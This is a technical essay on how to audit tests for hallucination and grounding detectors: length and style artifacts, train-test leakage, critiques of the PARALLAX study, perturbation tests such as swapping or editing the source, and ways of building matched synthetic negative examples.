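A detector that ignored every artifact could also score 90%, so we can't attribute 78 points of this detector's score to artifacts and 12 to checking the source. It is more informative to score both detectors again on the 220 examples that the response-only classifier got wrong. Suppose 44 of this detector's 100 mistakes are among them, with mistakes spread evenly over the two classes.

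| | All 1,000 | The 780 that response-only got right | The 220 that response-only got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-only classifier | 78% | 100% | 0% |
| Detector | 90% | 92.8% | 80% |

The response-only classifier scores 0% on the 220 because the builder chose examples it got wrong. A detector that used only the same cues would also score close to 0%, while one whose mistakes were unrelated to the cues would score about 90% in every column. This detector falls between those two cases, but much closer to the second.

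The 80% is too low an estimate of the detector's accuracy without the cues. In the 220 leftover examples, the cues point to the wrong label every time, so they mislead any detector that gives them some weight. A fairer estimate is the average of 92.8% and 80%, which is 86.4%. This corresponds to a test set where the response-only classifier is right exactly half the time. By this estimate, the cues added about four points to the detector's score.

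Wrong labels cause another bias, which averaging doesn't remove. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and the response-only classifier predicts the true class for 16 of those 20. Those 16 predictions count as mistakes, so the examples end up in the leftovers. Wrong labels then make up 2% of the whole set but 7% of the leftovers, so a detector that made no mistakes would score 98% on the whole set and 93% on the leftovers.

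There is evidence that this kind of selection favours disputed examples. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied an algorithm that filters out easy test examples. The remaining set contained a disproportionate number of examples on which annotators disagreed, and the ranking of the tested models could change with the model used for filtering. Selection also leaves few examples to test the detector on. With 220, the margin of error on its 80% score is about five points either way.

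When the main cue is length, comparing responses of similar length can control for it without discarding any data. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorts responses by length into four equal-sized groups and reports AUROC within each. Its own detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in the four groups, and an LLM judge scored between 0.894 and 0.968, so differences in length between the groups can't explain those scores. However, the group of longest responses ranged from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still affect the scores within it. The detector's AUROC was 0.865 on the longest tenth of all responses, which contained only 31 responses.

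### Step 4: a classifier that sees only the question or source

The same kind of classifier can be trained on the question alone, and then on the source alone. If every question appears once with a supported response and once with an unsupported one, neither input can predict the label, so the score will be near 50% whatever the quality of the data.

The check is useful when the two classes have different questions or sources, as in the edited parts of HaluBench. It is also useful when the recipe changes the source, for example by deleting the sentence that supported the response. If the builder chose at random which examples to alter, any score clearly above chance is worrying, because it means the alteration or the choice created a detectable difference between the classes.

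With natural errors, a classifier that sees only the question normally scores above chance, since some questions are harder than others. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly, using only a much smaller model's representation of the question. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, partly because a model can guess the answer to a yes/no question and partly because Llama knew some subjects better than others. When Seo and colleagues made sure that no subject appeared in both training and test data, the AUROC on ParaRel, the dataset with the highest score, fell from 0.83 to 0.58. Their labels record whether an answer was correct, and Llama had no source to work from, so the exact numbers may not carry over to grounding.

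Their results also show that subtracting a baseline from a detector's score can understate what the detector has learned. Seo and colleagues use this subtraction to estimate how much a probe learns about the model itself. On ParaRel, the probe's AUROC was 0.06 higher than the question-only baseline's. After they separated the subjects, both scores fell but the difference grew to 0.13. The probe could already predict errors in other ways before the subjects were separated, but the subtraction understated this ability because the question was so informative.

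### Step 5: a classifier that recognises the generator

When the two classes have different authors, the response-only classifier in step 3 may recognise the generator, but it can't separate the generator's style from the content of the errors.

To separate them, a tester can train a classifier to tell the generator's correct answers from the other author's, using questions that aren't in the test set, and then apply it to the test responses. The training answers contain no errors, so if the classifier's scores predict which test responses are unsupported, they do so through style. An AUROC of 0.8 would mean that a detector could do well just by recognising the generator. The two sets of training answers should be similar in length, or the classifier may only repeat the result of step 1.

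A related check is to have the generator reword 200 supported responses without changing their meaning, then run the response-only classifier from step 3 on the reworded versions. If the classifier now labels many of them unsupported, it probably learned the generator's style. Someone should read a sample before running the classifier, because rewording can introduce real errors.

*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that fake news detectors disproportionately classified model-written articles as fake, even when the articles were true. The effect could be worse for a grounding detector in use. A model writes every response it checks, so a detector that had learned to flag the generator's style might flag nearly all of them.

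Passing this check rules out only artifacts of the author's style. PHANTOM, for example, should pass because one model wrote both classes, even though the classes differ greatly in length.

### Step 6: near-duplicates across the split

The last check applies when a researcher trains a detector on one part of a dataset and tests it on another. The researcher lists everything that could link two examples, such as a shared source, question, original sentence or person, and counts how many of these appear in both parts. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), which corrects an earlier version of the same work, sets the standard that this count must be zero.

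A random split comes nowhere near this standard when each question has several answers. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) works through a case with ten answers per question and three quarters of the answers in the training set. A question avoids the overlap only if all ten answers land on the same side, so the chance of overlap is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944.

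In the paper's data, between 92.6% and 95.7% of questions appeared in both the training and test sets. According to the paper, splitting by question gives training and test sets of almost the same size as splitting by answer, so readers can't tell from the set sizes which method a study used.

Keeping related questions on the same side of the train-test split can lower one detector's score much more than another's. The dataset in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) had several questions about each scientist. A small neural network that read Llama's activations had an AUROC of 0.904 with a random split, but 0.765 when all questions about the same person stayed on one side. A different probe on the same questions fell only from 0.917 to 0.908.

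Leakage can also lower a score when the near-copies have opposite labels, as synthetic negatives and their originals do. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe that scored 24.4% under a random split, against a chance level of 50%. Each test example was nearly identical to a training example with the opposite label, so the probe predicted the wrong one. The score rose to 56% when the split kept each pair together. A score well below chance is a strong sign that the split has separated pairs.

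The looped-transformer study had both problems. One of its original probes scored 84.5% because the test set contained mirror images of its training data. With both members of each pair kept on the same side of the train/test split, the score was between 56.5% and 61.5%, depending on other settings. Another original probe scored 21.75% because 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set.

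A split is unsafe if the training and test sets share units, but measuring how much this changed a score requires making a new split and retraining the detector. Exact matching misses reworded copies, so the search should include pairs that share most of their words. Related examples also affect the margin of error. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) estimates its confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because ten answers to one question carry less information than answers to ten different questions.

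### PARALLAX: an audit of tests for probes

In May 2026, Hussain and Kantarcioglu published PARALLAX, a study of artifacts in the tests used for probes and similar detectors. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and six datasets: HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA, a legal dataset, RAGTruth and HaluBench. All 22 methods ran on Llama-3.3-70B, but the other 11 models were tested with only four methods on two datasets.

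Hussain and Kantarcioglu's control compares the text of responses without using a model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal dataset, 0.77 on HaluBench, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They treat a method's result as a possible artifact if it beats the control by less than 0.05. Two methods scored 1.00 on HaluEval, only 0.02 above the control.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also introduced DRIFT, a probe of how a model's activations change from layer to layer. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the dataset's ready-made answers, but only 0.62 when the model generated its own answers to the questions. Most of the older methods scored close to 0.5 on most datasets. They conclude that artifacts explain much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations.

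One artifact arises when a researcher puts a ready-made answer into the model's prompt and reads the activations as if the model had written it. Many probes are supposed to detect a model's uncertainty about its own answer. With someone else's answer in the prompt, the activations also reflect that text's length, style and wording, and a probe can learn from those features instead of the uncertainty.

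This is less of a concern for a classifier or LLM judge that compares a response with a source, because such a detector is meant to read the response, so having the text in its input is not a leak. The same is true of Rathmayr and colleagues' probe. These detectors can still exploit a difference in length or style between the two classes, but the six steps above already test for that.

Including an answer in the prompt is a choice about how to use the datasets, although PARALLAX describes it as built into them. HaluEval stores the right and wrong answers in separate fields. *CHORD* (2026) gives the model only the passage and the question and keeps the wrong answer for evaluation, while *aiXamine* (2025), which uses HaluEval to test LLM judges, puts either a right or a wrong answer in each prompt.

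### Do PARALLAX's conclusions hold?

The conclusion about HaluEval holds, but length is better evidence for it than the control is. The control is given the correct answer, which in HaluEval is the supported response itself, so a high score is almost guaranteed. Length alone reaches 0.970 without that information. The fall in DRIFT's score from 0.96 to 0.62 is also consistent with an artifact, but the live answers contained natural errors, which may be harder to detect, so the size of the fall doesn't measure the artifact alone.

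The conclusions about HaluBench are much weaker, because nearly all the unsupported answers that Ravi and colleagues put into it are synthetic. Only 160 of roughly 7,160, about 2%, are natural errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu nevertheless call it a "live-generation" dataset, meaning that models produced its answers in the ordinary way, and they treat success on it as evidence of real detection.

PARALLAX's most positive result is on HaluBench, where DRIFT and a simpler probe called SAPLMA both scored 0.91, well above the control. Hussain and Kantarcioglu recommend the two as the only consistently reliable methods, but on RAGTruth, where the errors are natural, they scored 0.47 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The control also seems to have been too weak for HaluBench, since the TF-IDF classifier in step 3 reached 0.842 there without the source or the correct answer. The two studies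 may have used different samples, but the probes' lead over a response-only classifier is probably closer to 0.07 than to the 0.14 that PARALLAX reports.

About two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, so some transfer between the two is to be expected. PARALLAX reports that a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.725 on HaluBench, and presents this as successful transfer between datasets.

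PARALLAX also goes too far in the other direction by calling 0.57 the ceiling for detecting RAGTruth's errors from a model's activations. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe reached 0.879 on RAGTruth, and even length alone reached 0.702 on the question-answering part. PARALLAX's probes trained on only about 400 RAGTruth examples, while Rathmayr and colleagues used more than 15,000. According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, PARALLAX's probes also had no answer text to use. Their low scores may reflect this setup more than the difficulty of finding the errors.

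Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other as well:

- **The control on HaluBench.** The main table gives 0.77, while a figure shows about 0.50. With the lower value, the probes' lead over the control would be 0.41 instead of 0.14.
- **The ceiling on RAGTruth.** The text says that no method exceeds 0.57, but the table gives 0.78 for a method based on the variance of activations.
- **DRIFT on MedHallu.** One table gives 0.55 and another 0.89.
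- **DRIFT on HaluEval.** The main table lists its 0.96 as the best result free of artifacts, although the control scored higher.

Some of these may be typos or results left over from an earlier run, but they affect the paper's main claims. For instance, if the 0.78 is correct, one method worked fairly well on natural errors, and the paper's conclusions don't account for it.

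## Checking whether a detector uses the source

To find out whether a detector relies on the cues an audit finds, a tester has to change the source or the response and check whether the verdict changes when it should. Most of these tests don't need access to the detector's training data or internals, so they also work on commercial products.

### One example, five changes

In the earlier library example, the Harlow Street library closed for repairs in March 2021 and reopened fourteen months later, according to the source. The response is "The library reopened in May 2022." The table compares two shortcuts with a detector that checks whether the source supports the response. One shortcut passes any response of eight words or fewer, and the other passes any response that shares at least half of its words with the source.

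| Change | Checks support | Length shortcut | Overlap shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Remove the source | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Swap in a report of a football match | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Swap in a text about another library, which reopened in June 2019 | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Change "fourteen months" to "sixteen months" in the source | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Reword the response: "The doors opened to readers again in May 2022." | Pass | Flag | Flag |

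The overlap shortcut gives the right verdict until the new source resembles the old one, so an unrelated source is an easy test.

A detector that flags everything would be right on all four changes to the source, so the table also needs rows where the correct verdict is "pass". A single wrong verdict doesn't prove that a detector is using a shortcut, because a detector that reads the source but can't add fourteen months to a date would also fail here. A tester therefore needs a hundred or more examples, including some that require no calculation.

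### Removing or swapping the source

Removing the source is the quickest test. Nothing then supports the response, so the detector should flag it. But an LLM judge may just reply that the source is missing, and a classifier was probably never trained on examples with an empty source, so its verdict may not show how it handles normal inputs.

Replacing the source with another one avoids this problem. This test is informative for supported responses, because most unsupported responses stay unsupported whatever the source. Elazar and colleagues took their replacement premises from random examples. A source on the same subject makes the test harder, but someone has to check that it doesn't also support the response.

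A changed verdict is weak evidence that a detector uses the source if the detector reacts to any change in the text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested for this in probes that estimate whether a language model treats a statement as true. They recorded each probe's output for a hypothesis alone, after its real premise, after an unrelated premise and after a string of random characters. They then divided the effect of the irrelevant text by the effect of the real premise. If a probe gives a hypothesis 0.50 alone, 0.80 after its real premise and 0.65 after an unrelated one, the unrelated premise has half the effect of the real one.

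The probes, tested on four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant ones often affected them too. A swap test therefore needs a control that changes the source but not the correct verdict, such as deleting a sentence unrelated to the response.

### Editing the source

A small edit to the source is harder to detect than a swap. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset builders make such edits by hand. A contrast set is a group of examples made by slightly changing one test example, usually so that the correct answer changes. Researchers who knew the data well wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and most edits took them one to three minutes.

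On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, a model scored 86.1% on the original test and 71.1% on the edited examples. It got every example right, including the original, in only 59.0% of the sets, a measure that Gardner and colleagues call consistency. They also tested people on four other datasets to see whether the edited examples were simply harder. The models' scores fell more than people's on all four, by 4.6 to 15.2 points compared with 0.4 to 6.8.

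For a grounding detector, the most useful edit changes only the source, so that the same response is supported in one version and unsupported in the other. A detector that ignores the source gives both versions the same verdict, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50%, and its consistency (the share of pairs where both verdicts are right) is 0%. Tossing a coin also gives 50% accuracy but 25% consistency, so both numbers are worth reporting.

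*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) found many such edits in Wikipedia's history. Annotators read about 305,000 revised sentences and judged that 107,000 of them changed a fact. Where possible, other annotators then wrote one claim that only the old version supports and one that only the new version supports. For example, one revision raised the sales figure for the Prius family of hybrid cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. One claim put sales below 5 million and the other put them above, so a detector can't get the answer by looking for the claim's number in the source.

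Wherever there are two opposing claims, the VitaminC dataset also pairs each version of a source with one supported and one unsupported claim, so traces of an edit to the source don't reveal the label.

A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of cases when the evidence changed in this way. After training on both FEVER and VitaminC, it did so in 86% of cases. Its accuracy on the ordinary FEVER test fell slightly, from 95.1% to 94.2%, so the test did not reveal the improvement.

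Some of the gain probably came from training on similar examples, because VitaminC's training data includes FEVER claims paired with evidence that annotators had edited for the same purpose. The gain was smaller, from 62.0% to 68.8%, on claims that other research teams had written to fool FEVER models. A larger version of the classifier went from 72.6% to 80.9%.

VitaminC's sources are single sentences, but a long document may state the same fact in several places, and the editor has to change all of them or the source will contradict itself. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a detector works. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can expose failures but can't rule them out, since nobody can write every possible edit.

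### Rewording a supported response

A detector should keep passing a supported response when only the wording changes. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o change summaries in seven ways that should leave them supported. The changes included paraphrases, simpler sentences, synonyms and equivalent negations, such as "was not closed" for "was open". They compared six detectors' scores before and after the changes. The texts were summaries of science fiction stories and European Court of Human Rights judgments, and answers based on computer science papers.

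AlignScore, a detector trained partly on entailment data, was among the least stable. Its scores for the legal summaries dropped sharply after paraphrasing, compression and equivalent negation. MiniCheck's scores hardly changed, except that equivalent negation lowered them, especially for the legal summaries. The results for UniEval are unclear, because the paper describes it in one place as sensitive to most of the changes and in another as relatively robust.

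MiniCheck's scores may have been stable partly because they started low. Its average score for the original texts was only 0.11 to 0.19 on the stories and the computer science answers, so the scores had little room to fall. The legal summaries started higher, at 0.47 to 0.60, and the problem with negation was clearest there.

Mujahid and colleagues also report changes in scores, but not how many supported summaries a detector would newly flag. They checked the rewrites with an entailment model but not with human readers, so some of the drops in score could be correct because the rewrite changed the meaning.

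A tester can get a more useful number by rewording 200 supported responses, having someone confirm that the meaning hasn't changed, and comparing the detector's false positive rate before and after. The sample should include responses that the detector wrongly flagged before rewording. If it contains only those that passed, borderline scores can cross the threshold in just one direction, and rewording will seem to raise the false positive rate more than it does.

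### Held-out recipes and generators

Another test of a detector trained on synthetic negatives is to leave some kinds of negative out of its training data. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, using models that are now old, including Claude 3 and Llama 2. They took 1,000 good replies from each of three collections of conversations, where the earlier conversation takes the place of a source. Six generators each wrote 3,000 bad replies per collection, divided equally between wrong names, irrelevant content and nonsense. In one reply with a wrong name, the basketball player LeBron James is the singer of a Chris Brown song.

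The table shows the average F1 of small classifiers trained on one generator's data.

| Conversations | Same generator, all error types | Error type left out of training | Other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDialKG | 0.920 | 0.771 | 0.813 |
| ReDial | 0.932 | 0.879 | 0.830 |
| SalesBot | 0.963 | 0.901 | 0.895 |

In Xie and colleagues' tests, detectors generalised poorly to wrong names, the one error type that was quite different from those they had trained on. When wrong names were left out of training, F1 fell from 0.858 to 0.451 on OpenDialKG, from 0.849 to 0.719 on ReDial and from 0.932 to 0.751 on SalesBot. Xie and colleagues call the loss on unseen error types small, but that holds only for irrelevant and nonsensical replies, where it was at most 0.024. Those two types are so alike that a detector trained without one can still learn from the other.

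How well a detector worked on negatives from other generators depended heavily on which generator had supplied its training data. On OpenDialKG, a detector trained on Llama-2-13B's negatives had an F1 of 0.977 on further negatives from that model and 0.651 on negatives from the other five generators. For a detector trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's negatives, the corresponding scores were 0.895 and 0.896. Llama's negatives were probably so easy to recognise that the detector could score well on them without learning anything that would help with subtler ones.

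The average F1 across generators was 0.846. Three quarters of the replies were bad, so if F1 treats bad replies as the positive class, a detector that flagged every reply would score slightly higher, at 0.857.

As in HalluPeer, even a good score on a new generator is weak evidence that a detector generalises, because Xie and colleagues gave all six generators the same instructions, three error types and worked examples. If the instructions make bad replies longer or vaguer than good ones, they may well do so for every generator, and a detector that relies on length or vagueness will seem to generalise.

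A better test uses a new recipe as well as a new generator, but keeps the same kind of sources and supported responses. The score may still fall because the new errors are harder to detect. To check this, the developer can train a second detector on the new recipe and test it on held-out examples. Suppose the original detector scores 92% on its own recipe and 70% on the new one, while the second detector scores 90% on the new one. In that case, a detector can clearly be trained to handle the new negatives, although the second one may be relying on new artifacts. Running both detectors on edited sources would help determine whether it is.

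### Answering from world knowledge

A detector can also ignore the source and judge whether a response is true using facts learned in training. This shortcut doesn't depend on artifacts in the responses, and it works on most test sets because supported responses are usually true and synthetic negatives are usually false. To expose it, a test must include responses that are true but unsupported by the source, or false but supported by it.

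Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built examples of the first kind by adding facts to correct news summaries. For example, they changed "Belfast" to "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article. Other summaries had a false addition, such as "a city in America", or no addition. LLM judges sorted the summaries into these three groups. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.461 across the groups, compared with 0.319 for random guessing.

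That score reflects more than grounding, because the judge also had to classify each addition as true or false. The team's sample of 30 GPT-4o errors is more informative. In 19 of them (63.3%), the judge found no hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the added fact as coming from the article. In another nine, it apparently labelled a true addition as false, and a grounding detector would have been right to flag those. When the team retrieved relevant passages and had the judge check each claim against them, the judge corrected 9 to 11 of the 19 errors.

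All the additions have the same grammatical form, so a detector trained on this data could simply learn to flag that form. The judge's instructions also need to specify whether to flag true additions, since some users wouldn't want them flagged.

Examples that are false but supported avoid that question. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM judges that mark answers against a reference answer, which serves as a very short source. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one of the same type. A judge that follows its instructions should accept an answer that matches the wrong reference and reject the true answer. The table shows accuracy with randomly swapped references on science questions, where most judges did worst.

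| Judge | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

With the wrong reference, a judge that answered only from memory would score 0%, and one that rejected every answer would score 50%. Most of the extra errors came from rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. When the wrong reference agreed with the judge's existing beliefs, the drop in score nearly disappeared, which is good evidence that the judge's own knowledge caused it.

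GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, although Lee and colleagues describe the weakness as shared by all the judges. The reasoning version of Qwen also did far better than the ordinary one. But on the science questions, prompting GPT-4o, an older model, to think step by step increased its drop from 48.7 points to 66.2. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced the drop to 34.1 points.

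Random swaps also exaggerate the problem, because some of the wrong references are absurd. For example, one names a non-footballer as the answer to a question about a goalkeeper. With plausible wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions was 77.1%. This figure is the better guide, because sources in real use are more likely to be plausibly wrong or out of date than absurd.

A tester can build a similar check with documents by writing two versions of a source on a well-known subject, one accurate and one with a fact changed. Each version is paired with a response that states the real fact and a response that states the changed one, which makes four pairs. A detector that relies on memory will pass the true response and flag the false one both times, getting two of the four pairs right. VitaminC includes fictional edits of this kind. Sources about invented subjects, like the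 Harlow Street library, are easier to write and keep memory from helping, but they don't show what a detector does when its memory conflicts with the source.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Probes for truth can learn shortcuts too. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on a Llama model's activations for true and false statements on several subjects. They tested the probes on statements on a subject left out of training, and on negated versions of the statements on that subject, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers of the model.

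| Training data | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements on other subjects | 81–83% | 37–41% | 72–77% | 43–56% |
| Ordinary statements on all subjects, plus negated ones on another subject | | 53–60% | | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six results in the first row were worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, because it would have classified each statement the same way as the original. The probes did better than that, so negation had some effect on them, but much less than it should have. Adding negated statements to the training data brought them only a little above chance.

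*Truth is Universal*, a later paper that discusses the negation failure, improves on this with a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. But von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found another way to make such probes fail. They told three language models to play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

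These probes are meant to detect truth rather than agreement with a source, but both tests are easy to adapt to grounding probes. The negation test requires careful labeling, because negating a response that contradicts the source usually makes it supported, but negating an invented detail doesn't. If the source never mentions a children's room, "The library has no children's room" is as unsupported as the claim that it has one.

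The role-play test is a reason to compare supported and unsupported responses to the same source. Otherwise, a probe could score well just by learning which sources tend to lead to errors.

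## Writing harder synthetic negatives

A dataset builder can guard against artifacts during construction by making supported and unsupported examples together, so that the same text appears under both labels. A detector then gains nothing from recognising the text. Several published methods use part of this approach, and their results on natural errors suggest how much each part helps.

### From a swapped name to four matched examples

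The table shows three ways to make a pair of responses for the earlier library source, in which the Harlow Street library closed in March 2021 and reopened fourteen months later. Each way improves on the one before.

| Method | Supported | Unsupported | Artifacts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes the answer and a program swaps a name | The library reopened in May 2022. | Lisbon reopened in May 2022. | Nonsense in the unsupported class |
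| One generator writes both responses | The library reopened in May 2022. | The library did not reopen until the summer of 2023. | Length, "not" and other habits of writing wrong answers |
| The generator makes one small edit to each response | The library opened again in May 2022. | The library reopened in May 2021. | The kind of edit: a verb in one class, a date in the other |

Using one generator removes the difference between authors. Small edits keep the lengths and most of the wording alike, and the harmless edit to the supported response keeps a detector from succeeding by noticing that the text was edited. But the detector could still learn which kinds of edit go with which label.

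The last step removes that cue too. The builder writes a second source that is identical except that the library "reopened two months later", and pairs each response with each source.

| Source | "The library opened again in May 2022." | "The library reopened in May 2021." |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened fourteen months later | Supported | Unsupported |
| Reopened two months later | Unsupported | Supported |

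Each response and each source now appears once with each label, as with VitaminC's opposing claims. A detector that reads only one of the two texts, or answers from memory, therefore gets only two of the four examples right.

Shortcuts that compare the two texts can survive this step. If the sources gave the reopening dates outright, a detector could get all four examples right by looking for "2022" or "2021" in the source. In the library set, the responses contain neither "fourteen" nor "two", so each response shares the same words with both sources and word overlap doesn't help. To rule out this shortcut, the builder has to change a fact that the reader must combine with another to check the response.

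The set still covers only one kind of error, a conflict over a date. The same design works for unsupported additions, which are more common in real outputs. One source could say that the library reopened with a new room for the under-tens, and the other that it had a new room for exam revision. One response would then mention a new children's room, and the other a new study room. Each response is supported by one source but contains an unsupported detail when paired with the other source.

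### What matching doesn't settle

Some sources are too long or too repetitive to edit safely, so the builder has to match the two classes in other ways. Discarding examples until the lengths match can be wasteful. In PHANTOM, about half of the supported answers would have no unsupported answer of similar length to pair with. It is better to give the generator the same target length for both classes.

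Using several generators and recipes makes a test less dependent on one model's tendencies, but each generator must write the same share of the supported responses as of the unsupported ones. If one model writes most of the unsupported responses, detectors can again use its style as a cue.

The builder should also read a few hundred natural errors from the models the detector will check, sort them by type, and make synthetic errors in similar proportions. People then need to check the labels, including those on the harmless edits. All four examples in a matched set, and anything else made from the same source, should be on the same side of the train-test split.

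### Making both classes read alike

*Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to make wrong summaries read like right ones. Its program blanked out some of the phrases in a sentence from a human-written news summary, and a language model filled the gaps. In about half of the model's training examples, the correct phrases appeared in a shuffled list, and in the rest the model had to supply them itself. To make negatives, the program removed the correct phrases from the list, so the model had to use wrong ones from the article or invent something. For example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges".

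This reduced the artifacts but left some. A classifier given only the summaries correctly labelled 69.4% of Falsesum's examples and 82.2% of FactCC's rule-based ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. The remaining cues may arise partly because people wrote the supported summaries, while a model filled in the unsupported ones.

Falsesum also improved detection of natural errors. Utama and colleagues added 100,000 of its examples to MultiNLI's training data and tested the resulting detector on four sets of human-labelled model summaries. Its average score was 74.2, against 69.0 with FactCC's examples and 51.4 with MultiNLI alone. Fewer artifacts and a wider range of errors may each explain part of this gain. Leaving out the errors that rearranged material from the article lowered the score by 5.0 points, while keeping only one member of each supported-unsupported pair lowered it by 1.1.

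The labels weren't very accurate. In a sample of 200 negatives, 86% of the rearrangements and 81% of the supposed inventions were actually unsupported. The model sometimes guessed the missing phrase correctly or chose one with nearly the same meaning.

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write both the supported and the unsupported examples. They collected ordinary chatbot responses and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once so that the source supported it and once so that it didn't. The prompt listed no error types, so GPT-4 could choose them.

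The resulting errors were more like natural errors than those in HaluEval or FADE, a dataset that alters entities in dialogue. The table shows the two patterns that differed most clearly.

| What the error adds | Natural | ASAPP method | HaluEval | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute of something already mentioned | 54% | 53% | 44% | 16% |
| A new person, place or thing | 5% | 16% | 37% | 68% |

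However, 31% of the natural errors fitted none of the categories, compared with 5% of the rewritten ones, so the method still missed many of the errors that occur in practice.

A small detector trained on the rewrites had an F1 of 0.762 on 312 human-labelled GPT-4 responses. The same model scored 0.702 when trained on HaluEval's negatives and 0.625 when trained on FADE's. With so few test responses, the lead over HaluEval could be partly luck. On a second dataset, the lead over the best earlier recipe was only 0.014.

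Rewriting the supported responses seemed to matter, because F1 fell to 0.683 when the original chatbot responses replaced them. But the drop doesn't show how much matching the style helped, because the rewrites also had more accurate labels. In a sample of 100, 51 of the rewrites were faithful to their sources, compared with 41 of the originals. About half of the rewrites were therefore mislabelled as "supported", which may be tolerable in training data but would make a test set unreliable.

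### Harmless edits and human labels

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) introduced SummEdits, a test with edited summaries in both the consistent and inconsistent classes. An annotator first checks that a summary is well written and agrees with its source. ChatGPT then produces many slightly edited versions, and the same annotator labels each as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. The test leaves out the borderline cases.

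In one summary of a research paper, changing "boosts" to "improves" preserved the meaning, while changing "limited" training data to "abundant" reversed it. The same generator made both edits, so a detector couldn't infer the label just from whether the summary had been edited.

This method also produces reliable labels cheaply. Once annotators have read the source and the original summary, they can judge each new version quickly. The dataset has 6,348 summaries from ten domains, including news, US bills and Shakespeare's plays. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.92 after borderline cases were removed. Each domain cost about $300, compared with the $6,000 that Laban and colleagues estimated for conventional annotation.

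The table gives the same detectors' balanced accuracy on three kinds of test, and shows how different a harder test can be from a more realistic one. SummaC uses entailment, QAFactEval compares answers to questions about the source and the summary, and DAE checks links between words. The middle column includes only SummEdits' news summaries, so that its subject matter is similar to that of the other two.

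| Detector | FactCC's rule-based errors | SummEdits, news | AggreFact, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 96.8% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
| QAFactEval | 93.6% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| DAE | 67.2% | 61.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 83.3% | 73.6% |

SummEdits estimated QAFactEval's performance on natural errors much more accurately than the rule-based test did, but it underestimated SummaC and DAE and apparently overestimated GPT-4. Making a test progressively harder can therefore make a detector look worse than it is. The rankings also differed, with DAE scoring best on the natural errors and worst on both synthetic tests.

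Some of GPT-4's apparent weakness on natural errors comes from bad labels. Laban and colleagues had an annotator examine 101 AggreFact summaries that GPT-4 had flagged but the dataset marked as consistent. In 80 of them, GPT-4 had identified a real error.

Some cues remain in SummEdits. About 18% of its inconsistent summaries contain an added negation. The detectors' balanced accuracy averaged 69.7% on these and 61.4% on changed names or phrases. This may be because negations make more obvious errors, or because the word "not" serves as a cue. Including negations that preserve the meaning among the supported edits, such as "was not closed" for "was open", would make the word less useful as a cue.

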